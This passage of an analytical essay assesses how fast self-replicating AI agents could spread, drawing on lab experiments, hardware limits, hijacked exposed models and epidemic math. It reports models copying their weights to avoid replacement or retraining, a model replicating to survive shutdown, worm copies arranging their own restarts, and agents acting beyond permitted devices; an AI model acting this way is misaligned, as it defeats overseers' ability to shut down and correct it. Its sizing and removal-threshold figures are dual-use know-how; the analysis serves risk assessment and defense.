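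Refusals also varied with details that had little to do with the harm involved. Qwen3.5-122B never refused in 114 runs against the second target, but refused in 327 of 421 runs in the third round. Air and colleagues attribute this to the name of one target, which appeared in the prompt.

Which rate to use depends on the attacker. The higher rates apply if the attacker has trained the refusals out of an open-weight model or found wording that avoids them. Otherwise, each replica that refuses makes no further copies, so the lower rates are more accurate.

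#### Tests that supplied the access

Some earlier studies measured only what comes after the break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute divided replication into separate tasks in a benchmark called RepliBench. The best models of the time were good at obtaining computing power, but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep their access. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, solved more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten tries at each task. The institute treats the benchmark mainly as a way to rule replication out, because a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

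Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan (2025) tested the steps together in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave each agent a passkey for a second container and told it to replicate itself there. They ran ten trials on each of 32 models, and 11 models succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. The group's first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), had reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two larger models.

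These rates look surprisingly high compared with the 6% that Claude Opus 4, a much stronger model, achieved in Palisade's tests. One likely reason is that the Fudan agents had less to do. The folder they had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model, although the researchers left some necessary software off the installation list so that the agent would have to notice what was missing. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an outside review, accepted that the agents in the first paper could copy themselves onto another file system, and argued that researchers should now ask what kinds of replication different systems can manage.

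Press coverage has made the Fudan result sound more like self-preservation than it was. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that the 11 models replicated when given prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed." In the main experiment, the prompt only told them to replicate. Pan and colleagues used an instruction about being killed in a separate trial with a single model. That model set up a background program that restarted it whenever someone stopped it.

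#### The Toronto worm and its shared GPUs

Guan and colleagues found that their small model often made mistakes when installing copies, so they gave the harness tools that package the worm's code, install its dependencies and launch it. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. The model still had to solve problems the tools couldn't, such as missing permissions or an unusual version of the operating system.

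That 88% doesn't include starting a new model. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at the same time, so all the copies ran their reasoning on a shared pool of GPUs outside the network, even those on the five machines that were supposed to have their own GPUs. The main experiment therefore tested the spread of the harness, while the researchers supplied the models.

In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm installed its code, started its own model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%. Palisade's results are similar on machines that the agent already controlled. Qwen3.6-27B got a replica working on 57% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83%.

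According to Guan and colleagues, the shared pool did not exaggerate how far the worm could spread, because a copy that can't start its own model uses one that is already running. But they acknowledge that the pool may have sped up the spread. An attacker who began with a single GPU might have many copies waiting for the same model.

### Repeating the cycle

A working replica adds to an outbreak only if it can replicate in turn. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a successful replica, restarting it and giving it a new target with a different flaw. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

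The agents took control of the target in 64% of runs at the first hop, 94% at the second and 96% at the third. But the share of those runs that ended in a working replica fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. A replica has to copy an installation that another agent improvised, which may be harder than copying the tidy one that the researchers set up. The target also changed at each hop, though, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. If later copies are worse at replicating, an outbreak would slow as it went on. The simple epidemic equation leaves this out because it treats every copy as equally infectious.

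In the chain across three continents, which used no saved states, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The researchers had planted the flaws and made the next machine reachable under the same name at every hop, so the agent didn't have to search for it.

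One successful chain shows that replication can continue without help, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen. If each hop succeeded a third of the time, as in the model's first-hop tests, about one chain in 27 would complete three hops. Palisade also ran trials in which the agent that installed each replica had to launch the next attack itself. In these trials, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B produced a working replica.

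The Toronto worm produced longer lines of descent, averaging about five generations and reaching seven at most. In one run it spread from a single machine to 27 others in five generations. Each new copy received its parent's information about which targets remained, and the installation tools made copying more uniform. The worm also had a week to recover from failures.

### How repeated attempts make up for failures

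Most of the Toronto worm's attempts to take over a machine failed, but it still ended up controlling 70% of the network because many copies could try the same machine. When a copy used up its allowance of steps on one target, it moved on to another, and a different copy could try the first target later. That attempt might take a different route, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

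The copies also cooperated. Each one reserved a target before attacking it, so that two copies didn't work on the same machine at once, and the others could use any password it found. After a first attempt on a machine failed, a later one could therefore succeed by using information the worm had found elsewhere.

Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

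1 − (1 − p)^n

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p = 0.44, at least one of two attempts would succeed 69% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 94% of the time. At that rate, the worm should have infected nearly the whole network within a week, but on average about ten of the 33 machines remained uninfected. Some machines were evidently easier to infect than others, which resisted attempts by one copy after another.

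The paper's averages also suggest that some machines are much easier to compromise than others. Guan and colleagues calculated a success rate for each machine and then averaged those rates. The average was 52% for machines with specific published flaws and 55% for those with more general weaknesses, such as poor configuration. Both are higher than the 44% success rate across all attempts, because easy machines are compromised after one or two tries, while hard ones add many failures to the total. An outbreak model that gave every machine the same 44% chance per attempt would underestimate how fast the easy machines are compromised and overestimate how many machines are compromised in the end.

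In this network, a failed attempt only delayed the worm. On a monitored network, each failure could also reveal the worm, so relying on many attempts would be riskier.

### Whether agents replicate without being told to

In nearly all of these experiments, people told the agents to replicate. Whether a model tries to replicate without being told to depends heavily on the situation researchers put it in, which may be why the UK AI Security Institute saw no such attempts while Zhang and colleagues saw many.

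Air and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024 in which researchers gave a model a reason to copy itself. In one, by Meinke and colleagues, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In the other, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled test, the model then exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The gap suggests that the model was responding to that particular threat rather than showing a general tendency. Both experiments used models that are now about two years old.

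Pan and colleagues report one case in which a model replicated without an explicit instruction. They gave Qwen2.5-72B a file announcing that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently. They asked it to analyse the file and try to "maintain the system's persistent operation and preserve ongoing processes" during the upgrade. The model copied itself to a new server. However, the instruction to keep the system running was close to an instruction to replicate, and this was a single trial of a single model.

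An agent may also copy itself because copying helps it do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, the agent has to keep a service responsive as demand changes. In the other, an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free up resources. Ordinary cloud software starts extra copies of a program in such conditions, so replication alone does not mean something has gone wrong. The framework focuses on agents that ignore limits on resources or instructions not to multiply, or that hide what they are doing.

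This makes it hard to count "spontaneous" attempts. A study that counts any copying the user didn't ask for will find more attempts than one that counts only copying against the user's wishes. Copying against the user's wishes matters more for an outbreak, since an agent that copies itself only to handle extra work would presumably stop when the work is done or when someone tells it to.

Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate, but they expect this could change. Developers are training agents to pursue goals over longer periods, and an agent is more likely to reach a distant goal if nobody shuts it down and it has plenty of computing power. Training that rewards success at long tasks could therefore also reward self-preservation. The argument is plausible, but the experiments described here measured existing models and didn't test the effects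 of such training.

Some elements of self-replication have appeared in incidents outside the laboratory. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists cases in which agents crossed the boundaries set for them or published software packages. An agent that escapes hasn't necessarily replicated, and Matsuoka distinguishes laboratory worms from evidence of uncontrolled spread on the public internet.

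### The objection that researchers planted the flaws

Kurtzer's criticisms of Zhou and Freeman's study largely apply to these experiments too. The researchers chose the flaws, left out defenders, ordered the agents to spread and, in the Palisade tests, told them which machine to attack.

Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each of their targets had one simple flaw, and each web application stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. A real attacker would usually need further steps to get from the application to the machine. They reply that other studies already measure how well agents break in, and that they set out to show what happens next. This is a fair defence of the replication results, since the later steps don't depend on how the agent got in, but not of the overall success rates, which would be lower on any target that was harder to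 enter.

Guan and colleagues have a stronger case that the individual flaws were realistic, because they chose them from public lists of weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit. They also point out that most real attacks use known flaws and careless configuration rather than new discoveries. But they accept that the number of flaws was artificial, since a real network also includes well-protected machines, and the worm would waste time on those before giving up. They say they were testing whether the worm could reason about varied targets, and that the basic threat is real whatever the prototype's limits.

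The University of Toronto, which hosted the work, notes in *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that building such a worm still takes technical expertise, and that the prototype can use newly published weaknesses but does not discover unknown ones.

GovAI instead sees the main bottleneck as developing powerful attacks that work on widely used software without any action by the user. A conventional worm needs such an attack because it enters every machine through the same flaw, so its reach depends on how many machines have that flaw. An agent that looks for a different weakness on each machine could spread without such an attack. How much that helps depends on how many machines have a weakness the agent can find, which can't be measured on a network where every machine has one.

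There is better evidence that agents can break into real or defended systems when they don't also have to replicate. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work and human operators stepped in at only four to six important decisions. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), leading models moved through imitation company networks and altered their attack code to get past defences on the target machine. However, a 2025 evaluation of 17 models found none that could complete an attack against state-of-the-art defences, though models have improved a great deal since.

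The planted flaws are a good reason to distrust the exact success rates, but agents may still be able to break into systems without them. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem for using these results in an epidemic model. Nobody removed the copies, so the experiments can help estimate how quickly each copy produces new ones, but not the reproduction number R.

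## The hardware a copy needs

Slammer was 404 bytes long, so any machine with the flaw it exploited could run it. An agent that carries its own weights needs a machine that it can break into and that has enough memory for its model, and most machines don't have enough. An agent can partly get around this limit by using a smaller model, sharing one model among many copies, or taking over a model that somebody else has installed.

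### Memory and speed

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the weights file stores all of them. Its size therefore follows from their number:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB. Quantisation shrinks the file by rounding each parameter to fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 13.5 GB, usually with a modest loss of quality.

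| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Typical hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB | Small boards and TV boxes with 4 GB |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | Laptops and high-end phones with 8 to 12 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | A graphics card with 24 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB | A data-centre GPU with 80 GB |
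| 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 5,000 GB | 2,500 GB | Several linked data-centre servers |

A device needs more memory than the weights take up, because the operating system and other programs use some of it. *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemma 4 model that takes up 2.6 GB needs a phone with at least 6 GB of memory.

The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. A conventional model with 27 billion parameters might store 2,048 numbers per token in each of 64 layers, at 2 bytes each, or about 0.26 MB per token. A context of 32,000 tokens would take 8.4 GB, bringing the total for the 4-bit version to about 22 GB. That fits on a 24 GB graphics card but not a 16 GB one. Some newer model designs need much less working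 memory.

Agents use long contexts, and Air and colleagues found that running out of context was a common reason for failed copies. In *Consumer Inference Systems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis counts a model as small for its phone benchmarks if it fits in 8 GB with a context of about 8,000 tokens. An agent that reads the output of its own commands could fill that context quickly.

Speed depends on memory too. To write one token, a standard model has to read all of its weights, which sets an upper limit:

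tokens per second ≤ gigabytes the memory can read per second / gigabytes of weights

A 13.5 GB model could write at most 74 tokens per second on a graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second, and about 7 on a laptop that reads 100. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports speeds for a 2.7-billion-parameter model. On a small board with 8 GB of memory, it wrote 12.8 tokens per second at 16 bits and 22.7 at 8 bits. The increase is close to the doubling the formula predicts, though the two versions ran on different software. The 8-bit version wrote 18 to 21 tokens per second on high-end phone processors and 4.4 on a mid-range one.

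### Sharing captured GPUs

The Toronto worm's copies on weak machines rely on captured machines with GPUs to do their reasoning, so not every machine has to hold the model. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network were supposed to have GPUs, so at most 15% of the network could have hosted a copy if each copy had to run its own model. Sharing allows all 33 machines to host one, including connected devices with far too little memory for any useful model.

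The captured GPUs then limit how much reasoning the copies can do. If each of G captured GPUs can serve c copies at full speed, at most c × G copies can work at full speed, however many machines the worm has infected. The Toronto network had 6.6 machines for every machine with a GPU, so each GPU would have to serve about seven copies. An 80 GB card holding the 4-bit model from the example above would have room for seven contexts of 32,000 tokens, while a 24 GB card would have room for one. Perhaps one in a hundred household devices has a suitable GPU, so most copies on such devices would spend much of their time waiting.

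The main Toronto experiment didn't measure this waiting, because the researchers supplied the GPUs. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, since its reasoning is spread over many infected machines. That is true once the worm controls several GPUs. Early in an outbreak, or on a network with only one suitable machine, all the copies could depend on the same GPU.

### Anthropic's study of cheap devices

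Zhou and Freeman's study of 12 October 2026 examined whether a replicating agent could run without GPUs. In one experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes, small devices that play internet video on a television. Each cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, Nolan reports. They split a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across the boxes. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 13 GB, far more than one box could hold.

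*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that the model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, which is about 34,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words, a day. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to produce one new copy, generating them alone would take about three days.

Captured boxes would also be less reliable than boxes in a laboratory, because people unplug their devices. The model can run only when every piece is available at once. If each of the 15 boxes were reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be reachable together only 46% of the time. The agent could keep spare copies of each piece, but it would then need more boxes for every working model. The experiment therefore shows that $825 worth of household hardware can run a fairly capable model, but not that boxes scattered across many homes could keep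 one running.

Other tests measured whether small models could do the installation work. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 hardware types, a step at which most of Palisade's agents failed. Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies. According to Nolan, the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%. But in Palisade's tests, replicas became less successful with each hop. Notes might prevent some of that decline, though 84% is the best result for later generations, not the average.

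Zhou and Freeman tested replication on eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each running software that imitates an Android device. They placed an agent on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the cycle, although Zhou and Freeman report that stronger models can too. Models with up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

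The devices in this test had an open port that required no login, so the researchers describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2, which directed the copying, ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed working models on other machines, but not copies of itself. With only five trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

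The study did not produce a complete replicator. The models small enough for cheap devices couldn't finish the cycle, and the open-weight model that finished it was too large for those devices. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman acknowledging this: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Their warning that such a replicator may be months away is based on how quickly small open-weight models had improved. They calculated that if that rate continued, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate. Even if it is right, the small model would have matched GLM-5.2 only on a test without passwords, and it would still have to run fast enough on the devices it captured. The doubling time of days is also a prediction, because the study didn't measure an outbreak on real devices.

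#### Replies to the study

According to Nolan, Kurtzer also wrote that the researchers had designed the experiment to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, instead called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. The objections are strong against the replication test but weaker against the TV-box experiment, which tested whether the hardware could run the model at all.

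Saxton responded with a small experiment on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that was already running the lights at home. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters wrote about 13 tokens per second, faster than most people read. It followed simple rules and gave the correct command to set the kitchen light to 40%. But when told that it could control only three devices, it still tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't one of them. The 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB, more than the 3 GB the board had free.

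A test of six prompts on one board is too small to establish how reliable such models are, but it suggests that speed isn't the main obstacle on the cheapest hardware. A model small enough to run on that hardware may make too many errors to complete a long chain of steps. Splitting a better model across many devices, as Zhou and Freeman did, makes it very slow.

### Hijacking models that others have installed

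An agent can avoid the installation problem by finding a model that is already running. Many people and companies run models on their own servers, and some leave them open to the internet without a password. Security researchers call stealing this computing power "LLMjacking".

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent built to do this. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security firm Symantec captured the agent's full set of instructions using a honeypot, a decoy system that imitates an unprotected AI service. They published their analysis on 21 October. The agent searches for exposed models, uses them to plan its attacks, and can take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It has about 74 tools for tasks that include stealing passwords, installing software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfecting machines it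 has lost.

The Symantec researchers say that none of the individual techniques is new. But now a hijacked model plans the attack and the victim pays for the computing power. The operators also stay anonymous and avoid having an AI company close their account.

Much less is known about how far the agent has spread. The honeypot recorded over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but this count includes all outside requests, not just the agent's, so it doesn't show how many machines the agent captured. The honeypot also didn't run the attacker's tools, so the researchers saw the agent's instructions but didn't see them succeed. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026), reported in late October that the campaign was still under way but gave no count of infected machines.

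It is also unclear whether this is a replicating agent in the sense used here. It recruits more AI systems and infects other machines with mining software, but Poireault doesn't report that those machines run further copies of the agent. It may be one program, or a few, using many stolen models. Still, it shows that criminals already search the internet for other people's models to use, and a replicating agent could use those models too.

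Ordinary computers may also come with a model that malicious software can use. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, described a prototype that relied entirely on a model already on the infected machine. The prototype worked after "some handholding", but most computers at the time had neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one, so it was limited to high-end desktops and new laptops with dedicated AI hardware. As more people buy such machines, an agent would need to bring its own model less often.

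### How many machines could host a model

We can roughly estimate how many suitable machines an agent could take over by multiplying the number in use by the share it could reach and break into. The machine counts below are round-number assumptions based on typical sales and how long people keep their devices. Each could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The share is harder to choose, but past worms provide a starting point. Code Red infected about 360,000 of the roughly 125 million hosts then on the internet, or 0.3%. Slammer infected about 75,000 out of roughly 170 million, or 0.04%. The table uses Slammer's share as the low figure. The high figure is 3%, ten times Code Red's share, because an agent can look for many different flaws, while each worm depended on flaws in one company's software.

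| Hardware | Machines in use | Model it could run at 4 bits | Machines an agent might capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with data-centre GPUs | 1–3 million | 100 billion parameters or more | 400–90,000 |
| PCs with at least 24 GB of graphics memory | 10–30 million | About 27 billion | 4,000–900,000 |
| Other PCs with at least 16 GB of memory | 500–900 million | About 12 billion, often slowly | 200,000–27 million |
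| Phones with at least 8 GB of memory | 1–2 billion | Up to about 9 billion, with short contexts | 400,000–60 million |

Exposed model servers need a separate calculation, because anyone can already reach them. If there are 50,000 to 300,000 such servers, and between a tenth and a half run a model good enough to direct an agent, then 5,000 to 150,000 are usable. Some are also in the first two rows of the table, but the overlap is small compared with the other uncertainties.

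For an agent like the Toronto worm, whose model needs a good GPU, the total is between about 10,000 and 1 million machines. Sharing would let these machines support more copies on weaker devices. The lower figure is less than a seventh the size of Slammer's outbreak, and the upper figure is nearly three times the size of Code Red's.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of machines an agent could break into. The high and low values for that share differ by a factor of 75, compared with two or three for the hardware. Testing how often agents can break into ordinary, unprepared machines would therefore narrow the range much more than a better count of GPUs would.

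Both ends of the range could also be wrong for particular kinds of hardware. Phones seldom accept unsolicited connections, so the agent might reach far fewer than 0.04% of them by direct attack. Data-centre servers are usually better guarded than home computers, but they are also more valuable, so an agent would have good reason to keep attacking them. The estimate includes only captured machines, and an attacker with money could rent others.

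### Whether the best models are too large to spread

The most capable models are too large for almost all of this hardware. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters and that models of this size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone of a model with 5 trillion parameters would fill 32 GPUs with 80 GB each, or at least 625 TV boxes. Even if each box were reachable 99.9% of the time, all 625 would be reachable at once only about half the time.

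*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that a current large model would also be easy to detect if it spread covertly, because training, storing and running it take so much computing power. The paper adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

These are good reasons to think that a leading company's largest model won't spread from one ordinary computer to another by copying its own weights. But a weaker model can cause an outbreak if it completes the cycle often enough. The Toronto worm managed to complete the cycle with a model that fits on a single GPU.

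Guan and colleagues think earlier researchers underestimated small models because they mistook a lack of knowledge for an inability to reason. A small model might correctly decide how to attack a server but not remember the exact commands. Guan's team uses a harness that supplies the missing information when the model needs it. In the experiments, the worm read the published descriptions of three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, and exploited all three. This is evidence that a good harness can partly compensate for a model's small size, but not fully, since the worm still often wrote faulty attack code.

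An attacker therefore faces a trade-off in choosing a model's size. A larger model would succeed against more of the machines it tried, as the Fudan tests of 19 models suggest, but fewer of those machines could run it, while a smaller model could run almost anywhere.

Progress in small models makes this trade-off easier for the attacker. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 performs close to the 26-billion-parameter version on benchmarks. Google aims the smaller model at laptops with at least 16 GB of memory, and the larger one at devices with dedicated AI GPUs. If smaller models can also gain the skills needed for replication, the number of existing machines able to run such an agent would grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions.

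## Estimating how fast a replicating agent could spread

How fast an outbreak grows at first depends on how often attempts to replicate succeed and how long each attempt takes. The laboratory tests measured both, and the results imply that a replicating agent facing easy targets and no defenders would double its numbers in anywhere from a few hours to about a day. Code Red, by comparison, doubled every 23 to 26 minutes. On a real network the agent could spread several times more slowly, mainly because it would first have to find suitable machines.

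### From success rates to doubling times

Suppose that every replica attacks one machine per cycle, that each attack produces a working replica with probability p, and that replicas keep attacking after they succeed. In each cycle, 100 replicas then produce 100p new ones on average, so the total grows by a factor of 1 + p. After n cycles, one replica has become (1 + p)^n, and the doubling time is:

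doubling time = cycle length × 0.693 / ln(1 + p)

When p is small, ln(1 + p) is close to p, so halving the success rate roughly doubles the doubling time.

Each hop in Palisade's chain across three continents took about 54 minutes. At that pace, the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, the model in that chain, against the first test target gives a doubling time of 2.2 hours. Qwen3.5-122B's 19% rate gives 3.6 hours, and its 6% rate at the third hop gives about 11 hours. These rates exclude refusals, and counting refusals as failures lengthens the doubling time from 2.2 to 2.6 hours for the smaller model and from 3.6 to about 9 hours for the larger one.

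The success rates come from small samples. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%, and its doubling time from 1.6 to 3.2 hours. The cycle length is even less certain, because it comes from a single chain of three successful hops. Air and colleagues say that replication generally takes 30 to 60 minutes. They don't report separately how long failed attempts take, which could be less time if the agent gives up early or more if a transfer stalls.

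The formula also assumes that replicas keep attacking. Palisade followed single lines of replicas, in which each one handed over to the next, and never ran a growing population. If every replica attacked only once, the reproduction number would equal p, and with p = 0.33 the outbreak would soon die out. An attacker would presumably design the agent to keep attacking, but nobody has tested how reliably Palisade's replicas would do so.

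A replica might also attack several machines at once. In the Toronto experiments, an A100 GPU could serve roughly three requests at a time. If each replica made three attacks per cycle without slowing down, the growth factor would be 1 + 3p, and the doubling time at p = 0.33 would fall from 2.2 hours to 54 minutes.

### The 13,000 replicas in Palisade's simulator

Palisade also published an interactive simulator that lets users set the number of targets, the network speed, the length of the outbreak and the success rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a scenario that uses the measured times and success rates and assumes unlimited targets. In it, Claude Opus produces 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. Palisade's researchers call this an upper limit, because real targets would be harder to find and break into.

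The number fits an 81% success rate, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, compounded every 45 minutes. Twelve hours contain 16 such cycles, and 1.81^16 is about 13,300. The total depends heavily on the success rate. With 54-minute cycles, near-certain success would give about 11,000 replicas in 12 hours, while a 33% success rate would give about 46.

But the 81% rate can't compound. Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of its own weights, so every new replica was a Qwen agent with a success rate of 19%. Only the original agent would keep succeeding 81% of the time. After n cycles, the number of replicas would be:

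0.81 × (1.19^n − 1) / 0.19

Over 16 cycles, this gives about 65 replicas instead of 13,000. Even 65 may be too high, because Qwen's success rate fell to 9% at the second hop and 6% at the third. If the replicas that Opus installed succeeded 9% of the time, and all later ones 6%, there would be about 25 replicas after 12 hours, 13 of them installed by the original agent.

The 81% rate could compound if an open-weight model became as good at this task as Opus 4.6. Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models partly to estimate what open-weight models will achieve as they catch up. With 54-minute cycles, the number of replicas would double about every 63 minutes and reach roughly 2,900 in 12 hours. The simulator's scenario is therefore better read as a rough warning about future open-weight models than as a result for the agents Palisade tested.

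Network speed also affects how fast an agent can spread. Sending Qwen3.5-122B's 119 GB of weights takes 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second but 2.6 hours at 100 megabits per second, which is almost three times as long as the whole cycle in Palisade's chain. Qwen3.6-27B's 54 GB would take 72 minutes at the slower speed. A doubling time of 2.2 hours therefore applies only to machines with fast connections, such as those in data centres.

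### The Toronto worm's week-long runs

The worm population did grow in the Toronto experiments. Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to reach half of the 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. If the worm followed the logistic curve from a single copy, its growth rate would be ln(32)/5, or 0.69 per day, and its doubling time would be one day.

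That curve predicts 26 infected machines after seven days, but the average was 20.4. If we assume that all but 22 machines are nearly impossible to infect, a curve that levels off at 22 matches both figures and gives a doubling time of 20 hours. However, this match is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape, because it comes from fitting two settings to two figures.

Guan and colleagues describe growth that was linear at first and then slowed, which suggests that it did not follow a logistic curve, since a logistic curve starts out exponential. A worm that gains three machines a day has no fixed doubling time. It goes from one machine to two in eight hours, but takes more than two and a half days to go from eight to 16. The difference between linear and exponential growth matters little over a week on 33 machines, but a great deal in a longer outbreak. After 30 days, a worm that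 gained three machines a day would have about 90, while one that doubled every day would in theory have a billion.

Several features of the experiment could have made growth look linear:

- The researchers supplied a fixed pool of GPUs, enough for about ten requests at a time in each network. Once more copies than that were busy, they had to share the same capacity. A real worm could add capacity by capturing GPUs.
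- The worm infected the easy machines early, so success rates fell as the number of attackers rose.
- The published curve is an average of 15 runs. If the runs took off at different times, their average would be straighter than any one of them.

The experiment therefore can't show whether the worm would grow exponentially on a large network. A doubling time of about a day summarizes the first week reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the next month.

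The copies also worked slowly. The paper's results for individual targets list nearly 1,000 attempts across the 15 runs, or about 66 per run. The number of copies rose from one to about 20 over the week, so each copy made fewer than one attempt per day on average. At the pace of Palisade's chain, an agent could make 27 per day. The Toronto worm, however, attacked more varied machines, had to explore the network itself, and may have left some copies waiting for a target or a GPU.

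The table compares these estimates with the two worm outbreaks. The last column assumes exponential growth throughout.

| Worm or agent | Basis | Doubling time | Time from 1 machine to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Observed outbreak | 8.5 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Code Red | Observed outbreak | 23–26 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, p = 0.33 | Calculated from laboratory tests | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
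| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop, p = 0.19 | Calculated from laboratory tests | 3.6 hours | 1.5 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop, p = 0.06 | Calculated from laboratory tests | 11 hours | 4.4 days |
| Toronto worm | Curve fitted to laboratory runs | About 1 day | About 10 days |
| Replicator on cheap household devices | Prediction by Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic | Days | Weeks |

A Code Red copy needed about 35 minutes for each new infection, and Qwen3.6-27B, the fastest agent in the table, would need about 2.7 hours. The gap is fairly small because Code Red sent several probes per second but nearly all of them missed, whereas the agent takes far longer over each attempt but succeeds in a third of them.

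### How much removal would stop the growth

Now suppose that defenders remove a share c of all replicas in each cycle. The number of replicas then changes by a factor of (1 + p)(1 − c) per cycle, so it stops growing when:

c = p / (1 + p)

For p = 0.33, defenders would have to remove about 25% of replicas per cycle, so the average replica could survive for at most about 3.6 hours. For p = 0.19, the removal threshold is 16% and the survival limit is 5.6 hours. For p = 0.06, they are about 6% and 16 hours. If the Toronto worm really doubled every day, the survival limit would be about a day and a half. The corresponding limits were 33 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for Slammer.

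People can respond within hours, but only once they know about an infection. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, even an agent that doubled every 11 hours would double more than 20 times, which in theory would produce several million replicas. That is more than the 10,000 to 1 million machines with good GPUs that an agent might capture. An agent that moves 100 GB files may be easier to notice than the average intruder, but defenders would have to find it many times faster than that median.

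The threshold also assumes that every replica is equally likely to be found. Suppose defenders quickly remove four fifths of replicas but can't see the rest, perhaps because they are on unmonitored machines. The hidden replicas would keep multiplying, even though the average removal rate at first looked high enough.

A single missed copy can start a second wave of infections, as happened in one run of the Toronto experiments. Guan and colleagues had mistakenly packaged the worm with a file containing the test network's administrator passwords. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the worm down by hand but missed one copy, which still had the passwords and began spreading again. They left this run out of their main results. In two other runs, the worm arranged, without being told to, for a copy to restart after being stopped, so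 stopping a running copy is not always enough to remove it.

### Text that spreads between connected agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published outbreak forecast for AI agents, but for a different kind of worm. It studies text that spreads between OpenClaw agents through shared chats and add-ons. Like Morris II, this worm uses agents people have already installed. An infected agent gets another agent to save the text in its settings, and the text includes instructions to pass it on.

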